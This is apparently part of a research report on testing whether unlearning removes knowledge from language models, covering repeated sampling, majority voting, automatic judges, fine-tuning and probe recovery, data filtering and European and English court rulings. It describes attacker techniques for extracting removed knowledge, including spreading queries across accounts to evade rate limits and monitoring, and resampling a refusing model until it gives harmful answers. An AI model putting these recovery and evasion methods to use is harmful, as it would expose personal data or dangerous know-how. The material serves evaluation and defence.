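
Some facts have no outside check. If no other record names an invented author's birthplace, the attacker can only ask many times and pick the town that comes up most often, which researchers call majority voting. (The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.)

Suppose that before unlearning, a model names the right town in 30% of its answers and one particular wrong town in 20%. The rest of its answers are spread thinly over many other towns. Unlearning swaps the two percentages. The table shows how often majority voting picks the right town.

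| Model | 1 answer | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 30% | 92% | almost 100% |
| After unlearning | 20% | 8% | almost 0% |

Both models are practically certain to name the right town at least once in 100 answers, so a test that counts leaks would rate them equally bad. But if an attacker can only choose the most common answer, extra answers make the right choice more likely with the first model and less likely with the second. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. More samples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't change which answer the model is most likely to give. An attacker who can act on two towns would still have the right one with the second model, because it is that model's second most common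 answer.

A wrong answer may be more common than the right one. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930, who is Moshe Ben-David. Reisizadeh and colleagues put it to a model unlearned with NPO. The most revealing of 128 answers was Amos Golan with top-p at 0.2 and Moshe Ben-David with top-p at 1. They don't give the counts, but Amos Golan is probably the more common answer, and an attacker who went by frequency would choose it. The retrained model also answered Amos Golan, so this seems to be what a model guesses when it hasn't learned the answer. An attacker who knew that could discount the name, but couldn't work it out from the counts alone.

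In the published results for NPO, on the 19% of questions where the greedy answer leaked, most sampled answers leaked too, but few did on the other questions. Majority voting would therefore probably recover about a fifth of the facts in the forget set, far fewer than leak@128 suggests. The greedy test is far too lenient for a password, which an attacker can check, but it may be a reasonable guide to what an attacker can learn when there is no way to check.

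An attacker whose verifier makes mistakes can count the answers that pass and choose the most common one. Suppose that, in 10,000 answers, the right town appears 10 times (0.1%) and the most common wrong town 500 times (5%). If the verifier passes every right answer and a random 1% of wrong ones, 10 mentions of the right town and about 5 of the wrong one remain, so the attacker chooses correctly. But a verifier will usually give the same verdict each time it checks the same town. If it accepts the wrong town, all 500 mentions pass and the attacker is no better off.

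### The gap between having an answer and finding it

Studies of repeated sampling in ordinary tasks have measured this gap by comparing coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, with how often a selection method picks a right answer. With a yes-or-no scorer, leak@k is coverage applied to facts that the model should not know.

Brown and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3 8B, answer 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The researchers also tried to select the correct answer without an answer key, using majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems. An attacker relying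 on such a method would have chosen a wrong answer for more than half of the problems, even though nearly all of them had a correct answer among the samples.

Later work has narrowed the gap considerably. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more reliable. They needed correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. On four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, the average results were:

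| Way of choosing an answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| 33 combined verifiers | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The combined verifiers closed about four fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and choosing perfectly. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate them, which kept about 98% of their accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. Any protection that relies on selection being difficult or compute-intensive will probably weaken.

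However, these conditions favoured the verifiers, because the first answer was already right more than two thirds of the time. On a harder set of mathematics problems, where few of the samples were right, the method had trouble picking a right one. An attacker would have the same difficulty on nearly every question with a well-unlearned model. The attacker also could not count on the model to check its own answers, since a self-verification method in the same comparison scored 66.9%, slightly worse than taking the first answer.

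An attacker's ability to recognise the right answer also depends on the kind of knowledge the developer has removed. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the explanations that accompanied right answers to easier, school-level problems. More than 90% were sound, even on problems that the model rarely got right, so a good verifier would have had sound reasoning to check. A verifier can also check a procedure or a proof step by step, and a stronger model should do this better. But an author's birthplace has no steps to check. A stronger model can confirm it only if it already contains information about the author, in which case the attacker may not need the unlearned model. Better verifiers therefore threaten claims about removed technical knowledge more than claims about isolated personal facts.

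### Automatic judges make mistakes too

Testers also depend on verifiers, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers by hand. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the result can depend on the choice. They sent the chatbot Llama 2 7B 50 requests that it should refuse. When it answered each request once, none of their three automatic checks found a success. They then sampled 100 answers to each request, without changing the wording, and counted a request as successful if the check accepted an answer to it:

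| Check | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| No answer-refusing phrase from a fixed list | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Stricter language-model judge | 50% |
| Reading by hand | about 42% |

The first check accepts anything that doesn't sound like a refusal, including incoherent text that contains words from the request. More than half of its successes seem to have been false. The figure from reading by hand is also uncertain, since the researchers call it informal and based on subjective judgment. Still, it is close to the stricter judge's figure, and both suggest that a model that appeared to refuse everything gave a harmful answer to at least 40% of the requests within 100 tries.

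It isn't always obvious which judge is stricter. In another part of the study, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the language-model judge found 56. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the two may define success differently.

*DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defending chatbots, compared several models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three human experts. The best model agreed with the experts 98.3% of the time. That may not be accurate enough for repeated sampling, where a single false alarm counts as a leak. A judge whose mistakes are independent could wrongly flag no more than about one clean answer in 2,000 if fewer than 5% of batches of 100 clean answers are to contain a false alarm.

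Other judges mostly make the opposite error, missing true successes. The automatic evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the true successes. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in computer security. Its rate of false successes was below 3% for every model except one, where it was 4.6%.

Repeated sampling affects these two kinds of error differently. If a model leaks five times in a batch and the judge independently misses each leak with probability 23.6%, it will miss all five less than once in 1,000 batches. But each clean answer adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with many samples will therefore tend to overstate leakage, unless the judge consistently fails to recognise a particular kind of leak. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating a judge on the whole procedure, including the step that selects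 one answer from many.

A tester could also use the 200 answers per question that Reisizadeh and colleagues drew for leak@k to measure how often the right answer is the most common one. For a password, leak@k at the attacker's full budget is the figure that matters. For an author's birthplace that nobody can look up, the share of questions where the most common answer is right is closer to what an attacker would learn. But if the author had asked for the birthplace to be deleted, every appearance of it would count as a leak.

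## Whether sampling matters when the attacker holds the weights

Sampling tests only what an attacker can learn by asking questions. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also train the model further or read its internal values. Either method may recover knowledge that almost never appears in sampled answers, so a low residual probability is weak evidence of removal when the weights are public.

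In their survey, Shankar and colleagues sort attackers by their level of access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, a gray-box attacker also knows facts such as its architecture, and a white-box attacker has the weights. Most published tests of unlearning assume a black-box attacker. According to the survey, this assumption understates the threat in most real deployments.

Holding the weights also makes sampling more powerful. An attacker can draw about 11.5 million answers a day from a model as small as the one Reisizadeh and colleagues used on TOFU. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a leak, 1,000 answers have a 0.1% chance of including one, but a day of sampling will almost certainly produce one. The attacker can also choose the temperature and top-p, and the developer can't recall copies of the weights if someone discovers a leak later.

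### Query limits on hosted models

Many models, however, are available only through a company's servers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that such a company can monitor and filter both requests and answers. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, because dedicated teams will watch for and block them.

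A limit on requests also caps the number of attempts N, but the cap depends on how many accounts an attacker can open. At 100 requests a day per account, an attacker with ten accounts can draw 365,000 answers in a year. To keep the chance of any leak below 1%, the per-answer leak probability p would have to be below about one in 36 million.

Monitoring can limit how many answers an attacker samples. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of getting the account blocked, and each answer has a 0.01% chance of leaking. The attacker gets about 100 answers before the block, and the chance that at least one leaks is about 1%. With 100 accounts, that chance rises to 63%. Monitoring works best when the requests are easy to recognise, but a question about an author's birthplace looks like any other question, and the people who see the answer may be ordinary users who have broken no rule.

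A hosted model can also leak through questions that the tester didn't ask. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect questions, such as which continent, rather than which country, a historical figure was a citizen of. On one model, unlearning with NPO cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. A low residual probability on the direct question would not have revealed the leak.

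### Bringing knowledge back by further training

It is hard to tell whether further training recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguished these by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Any improvement on the facts left out of retraining had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

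They compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same extra training. For facts learned in the original training, every unlearning method they tested left at least 88% of the accuracy recoverable, as long as the method had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. Someone who adapts a downloaded model for an innocent purpose might therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

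Deeb and Roger found one exception when they taught a model random birth years in a short extra training run and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. With four options, a model that only guessed would have a rate of at least 25%, so little knowledge seems to have come back. The recovery rate for RMU was still high. Models also learn TOFU's fictional author profiles through short extra training, so unlearning may be easier to undo in practice than tests on TOFU suggest.

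Deeb and Roger consider a fact fully removed if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Further training can disprove removal in this sense but cannot prove it. An edit might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that restoring some facts would not restore the others. A proof of (ε, δ)-unlearning would avoid this problem because it also covers further training.

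Compressing the weights can weaken unlearning. Many users round the weights to save memory, and if unlearning changed them by less than the rounding step, the rounded model may be the same as a rounded copy of the original. Qian and colleagues tested rounding alongside repeated sampling, using six unlearning methods on three models, and concluded that existing methods remain vulnerable to recovery of the removed knowledge.

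### Knowledge left in hidden layers

An attacker with the weights can also look for a fact in the model's internal values instead of sampling answers. Adding the same amount to every token score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 have the same effect as 7 and 6. If a fact is stored in values that shift all the scores equally, no number of samples will reveal it, but a decoder trained on the internal values might.

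Reisizadeh and colleagues base their theorem about hidden knowledge on this idea. The theorem also assumes that the internal values contain random noise independent of the prompt, which contradicts the paper's description of them as fully determined by the prompt. The argument about equal shifts holds without that assumption, but it shows only that knowledge can be hidden this way.

Probes provide evidence that unlearned models can retain information they no longer output. On a MUSE-News question about the year of a celebrity's stag party, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe on an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005. The probes also recovered substantial parts of news articles that the NPO model almost never continued word for word. On WMDP's biology questions, they recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. Li and colleagues' classifier had found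 almost nothing in the RMU model's internal values, even though it only had to choose between four options.

These experiments compare unlearned models with the original but not with a retrained one, so some of the recovered content may be informed guessing.

The researchers also compared leak@64 with what the model revealed after brief further training on part of the forget set. The table shows the results for MUSE-News questions, scored from 0 to 100 by how much of the true answer appears. SAM and SURE are designed to make unlearning harder to undo. PARS, the researchers' own method, trains probes to extract the knowledge and trains the model to defeat them.

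| Model | Ordinary test | leak@64 | Ordinary test after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 96.4 | not tested |
| GradDiff | 53.4 | 93.2 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 92.0 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 41.3 | 90.9 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 38.7 | 88.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 42.3 | 83.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 40.1 | 80.6 | 45.3 |

Methods with a lower leak@64 mostly revealed less after further training too, so sampling gave some indication of what an attacker with the weights could recover. But the ordinary test predicted the methods' ranking after further training about as well. On TOFU, RMU had the highest leak@64, but after further training GradDiff leaked on more questions (31.9%, compared with 26.4% for RMU).

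An attacker with the weights could also train the model further and then sample repeatedly, a combination that the paper does not measure.

Some of the apparent recovery is new learning, because the researchers trained on part of the forget set and tested on all of it. On word-for-word continuation of news articles, the model scored 56.3 before unlearning, while GradDiff and SimNPO scored 73.2 and 78.9 after further training. Recovery of old knowledge can hardly explain scores higher than the original model's.

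PARS did best on most of these measures, but it was far from removing the knowledge completely. Its leak@64 on TOFU was 73.7%, only about 13% below the original model's, although the paper's introduction gives a reduction of 82.7%.

### Leaving the material out of training

If unlearning tends to hide knowledge, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to hazardous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed between 8% and 10% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

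On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. When the researchers removed the questions that depend on comparing options and scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the comparison methods, which modify a finished model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal values for harmful text. This is what one would expect if the filtered models never had the knowledge and circuit breaking had only hidden it.

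O'Brien and colleagues call this amount of further training modest in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think good training text may be harder to obtain. WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

Any model can learn a subject from enough suitable text, so resistance to further training has to be judged against a model that never knew the subject. If an unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than one trained on data filtered to exclude it, the unlearned model probably still had some of it. Deeb and Roger criticised earlier tests of relearning speed for lacking a reliable baseline. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, which could provide one.

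Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made it harder to get answers this way, but no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. A residual probability measured without documents therefore doesn't apply to the same model with a search tool, even when the model runs on a company's own servers.

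A recent commercial example shows a much smaller effect. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, but about five sixths of the improvement over K3 remained.

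Repeated attempts could cancel much of that reduction. If the test allowed one attempt per task and every task had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the original training on text. The removal therefore probably affected only this later stage, and the model may have kept what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start. They expect filtering to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time.

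In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights were available.

### What a low residual probability shows in each setting

If a model leaks a fact clearly more often than a model retrained without it, the developer has not removed the fact, whether the model is hosted or downloadable. Anyone with the weights can also sample answers, so a low residual probability is necessary in both settings.

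For a hosted model, a low residual probability supports a claim about what users can get by asking, but only up to a stated number of attempts. The company hosting the model also has to enforce that limit across accounts, test other wordings of the prompts and keep the settings it tested. If it lets customers train the model further, it needs the same evidence as for a downloadable model.

For a downloadable model, sampling is a useful first check because it can expose a failure without further training. A model that passes should still be tested with a serious attempt to bring the knowledge back. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such an attempt from August 2025, on a model whose weights the company was releasing. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, and it still did worse than the company's hosted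 model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is what one well-resourced team achieved, and a different team might do better. A developer still has to decide how much effort to expect from an attacker.

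## What limits regulators, courts and developers have set

European data protection law requires developers to allow for any means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use. The main official text on language models does not define this standard as a probability or a number of attempts.

### Personal data

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation. The Irish authority had asked the board when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Developers care about the answer because the regulation does not apply to anonymous information.

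The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data it was trained on: that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, "intentionally or not". The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", a word it takes from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. One of these, *Breyer* (2016), applies the word where identifying someone would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour.

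The number of attempts matters because attempts cost money. If each answer costs a tenth of a cent and a model leaks an address once in a thousand answers, the first leak costs an attacker about a dollar on average. At one leak in a million answers it costs about $1,000, and at one in a billion about $1 million. Many people might spend a dollar to find an address, but hardly anyone would spend a million. The EDPB also tells authorities to consider technological developments, so a residual probability low enough today may be too high once answers become ten times cheaper.

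The cost of sampling many answers does not prevent accidental leaks, because many users can each pay for one. If a million people each ask the same question once, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the address, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it.

The words "any data subject" make the test stricter than most published measurements, which average over many questions. A model trained on data about a million people could leak one person's address every time it was asked and never leak anyone else's. Its leak probability, averaged over everyone, would be one in a million, but it would fail the test. The EDPB also notes that a model can produce inaccurate personal data because it infers the data statistically. A scorer that counts only correct answers would miss these inaccurate outputs.

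In practice the developer has to choose a figure and defend it. The EDPB wants authorities to look at the number, frequency and quality of the developer's tests, and says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Ideally the developer's records include estimates of how likely re-identification is. If the authority still can't confirm that the developer's steps to anonymise the model worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

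Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that is open to the public. They should also consider direct access to the model, because a restriction on outputs may make data harder to obtain through queries but not stop someone who holds the weights. A developer who publishes a model therefore can't rely on a low top-p to protect the data.

The Opinion addresses whether a whole model is anonymous, not when a developer has met one person's request for deletion. A model could retain nothing about that person and still contain data about thousands of others. The test would be easy to adapt to such requests because it already works person by person, but that would go beyond what the EDPB wrote. When it adopted the Opinion, the EDPB was also planning guidelines on anonymisation and on collecting web data for generative AI.

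### Memorised lyrics

Courts have had to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) concerns the lyrics of nine songs and GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. Web search was off in the customised versions they used. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics.

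According to the published headnotes, a court can establish that a model has memorised a work by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. Memorised lyrics are a copy under German law even if they are spread across the model's parameters with no separate file. datenrecht.ch quotes the court as finding it sufficient that the texts are reproducibly present in the model. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. This agrees with researchers' measurements of long exact passages, but the same reasoning would not work for a birthplace, which is short and simple.

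GEMA and OpenAI disputed how often the lyrics appeared. GEMA argued that the token probabilities for memorised text were often close to 100%, so the chatbot would reproduce it consistently even with random sampling. OpenAI replied that GEMA's own evidence showed inconsistent outputs, and that GEMA had provoked them by trying the prompts several times. Both could be right about consistency. If every token of a 200-token lyric has a probability of 99%, the chatbot reproduces the whole lyric exactly in only 13% of answers. At 99.9% per token, it does so in 82%.

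GEMA also argued that a model should count as a copy if it makes the work perceptible "with a certain probability", but didn't specify the probability. The headnotes give no figure either, and rely on the simplicity of the prompt. The company also remains responsible for the output when the prompt is simple, but a user who provokes a copy may become responsible for it.

The resulting order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics, in whole or in part, in its models or its chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost up to €250,000, so even rare leaks could be costly. The order also covers altered versions in the answers, so the probability of generating one exact text would understate the company's legal risk.

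OpenAI told the court that it could not fully prevent such outputs, because training cannot be reversed and current research offers no way to unlearn a particular text. GEMA replied that OpenAI could train a new model on data with duplicates properly removed, or buy licences. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when the music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026) at the end of July.

### Choosing the most striking of many outputs

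The second Munich case comes much closer to repeated sampling. GEMA sued Suno, whose system generates music, over six songs, and the same court ruled for GEMA in July 2026. LG München I (2026) records how many times GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each prompt. They supplied the original lyrics, a musical style and the title, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno made two recordings for each prompt, and GEMA submitted the one it thought showed the infringement most strikingly.

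The last column of the table shows how common infringing recordings would have been if the one GEMA chose had been the only one that infringed.

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Rate if only one infringed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atemlos durch die Nacht | 176 | 352 | 0.3% |
| Big in Japan | 124 | 248 | 0.4% |
| Daddy Cool | 14 | 28 | 3.6% |
| Forever Young | 12 | 24 | 4.2% |
| Rasputin | 8 | 16 | 6.3% |
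| Mambo No. 5 | 4 | 8 | 12.5% |

GEMA said the other prompts had also produced infringing recordings. If so, the true rates were higher. Its procedure resembles leak@k because it judges the system by the most revealing of many outputs. The table shows why a court would need to know k, since one striking recording out of eight is much stronger evidence of a common problem than one out of 352.

Suno objected that GEMA had made 338 targeted attempts over several months. It also argued that the full lyrics largely dictated the rhythm and melodic contour, and that people don't normally use the system this way. GEMA pointed to public forums where users described using it this way. The court found against Suno over both the copies in the model and the recordings, so the number of attempts was not a complete defence, at least in this case. The ruling was not yet final when *KI-Urteil* appeared.

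By the standard of reasonable means, 338 prompts is not many. One month of Suno's $30 subscription allowed 2,000 songs, enough for all 676 recordings. More than 10 million people had used the service by May 2024.

Suno said it had since added a filter that stops users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA answered that such measures only prevent the output and leave the memorised music in the model. The court's order separately bans storing the songs as parameters in Germany, so a company can't comply just by making the model less likely to reproduce them.

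Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. The advice does not bind the judges, but a ruling from that court could eventually matter more than either Munich judgment.

### The English ruling on Stability AI

The English High Court reached the opposite result in 2025, in a case about Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images argued that bringing the model into the United Kingdom amounted to dealing in an infringing copy of its photographs. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the court rejected this argument because the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of the photographs.

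The two countries' courts disagree less than the results suggest. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that making the weights would have been an infringement if done in the United Kingdom. The ruling therefore did not depend on how often, or how easily, the model could reproduce a photograph.

The judge thought the meaning of "infringing copy" should go to the Court of Appeal, because no British court had considered it for AI models. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case there. If Getty wins, a model could count as an infringing copy because its developer trained it abroad on protected works without permission, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Unlearning might then be no defence, because even a model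 that never reproduced a photograph would still have the same training history.

In Munich, by contrast, making the lyrics impossible to reproduce would remove the evidence the court relied on. The developer's position would be less certain if the lyrics still appeared rarely, such as once in 10,000 answers to a simple question. GEMA could still produce a copy by asking often enough, but OpenAI would have a better argument that GEMA had provoked the output.

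### What developers have published

Developers' published figures measure several different things. Hayes and colleagues cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples of measuring memorised text with greedy decoding, which means one attempt per passage.

Google's guarantee for VaultGemma sets a numerical limit that holds for any number of attempts to extract a text. The limit is relative to a model that never saw the text, so it does not cap the absolute chance of a leak.

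The results that OpenAI and Moonshot AI published on hazardous knowledge measure capability. They help show how useful a model would be to an attacker, but they don't set a limit on how often the model may give a particular dangerous answer.

To convert a capability score into such a limit, a developer would have to report how often the model succeeds at each task for a given number of attempts, and say how many attempts it expects an attacker to make. Moonshot AI's score of 81% on a hacking test, for example, does not show whether the model would succeed at the remaining tasks on the second attempt or the millionth.

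### Why tolerance depends on the information

Hayes and colleagues leave the number of attempts n and the accepted chance of extraction p to the developer, because tolerance depends on the kind of information. The accepted chance strongly affects the limit for each answer. Suppose a host limits an attacker to 1,000 answers. If it accepts a 50% chance that a stock phrase appears at least once, each answer can have at most about a 0.07% chance of reproducing the phrase. If it accepts only a 1% chance that an address appears, the limit per answer is about 0.001%. For a procedure so dangerous that the host accepts only a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is about one in a billion, almost 700,000 times lower than for the phrase.

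Tying n to an attacker's query budget, as Hayes and colleagues suggest, covers only a single adversary and leaves out the accidental leaks that the EDPB includes. The number of accidental leaks depends on how many people ask. Even if no user asks more than once, a popular song needs a much lower leak probability than an obscure one to keep the expected number of copies the same.

Hayes and colleagues also describe n as the size of a crowd that hides the true text. A crowd of candidate phone numbers protects the real one only if an attacker can't call them all, so the appropriate limit also depends on how easily someone can check the information.

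Hayes and colleagues see the freedom to choose n and p as an advantage, because it lets developers fit the test to the risk. That freedom also lets a developer who wants a good result pick a small n after seeing the data. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to state n, p and its reasons for choosing them before testing begins, without setting a single number for all kinds of information.
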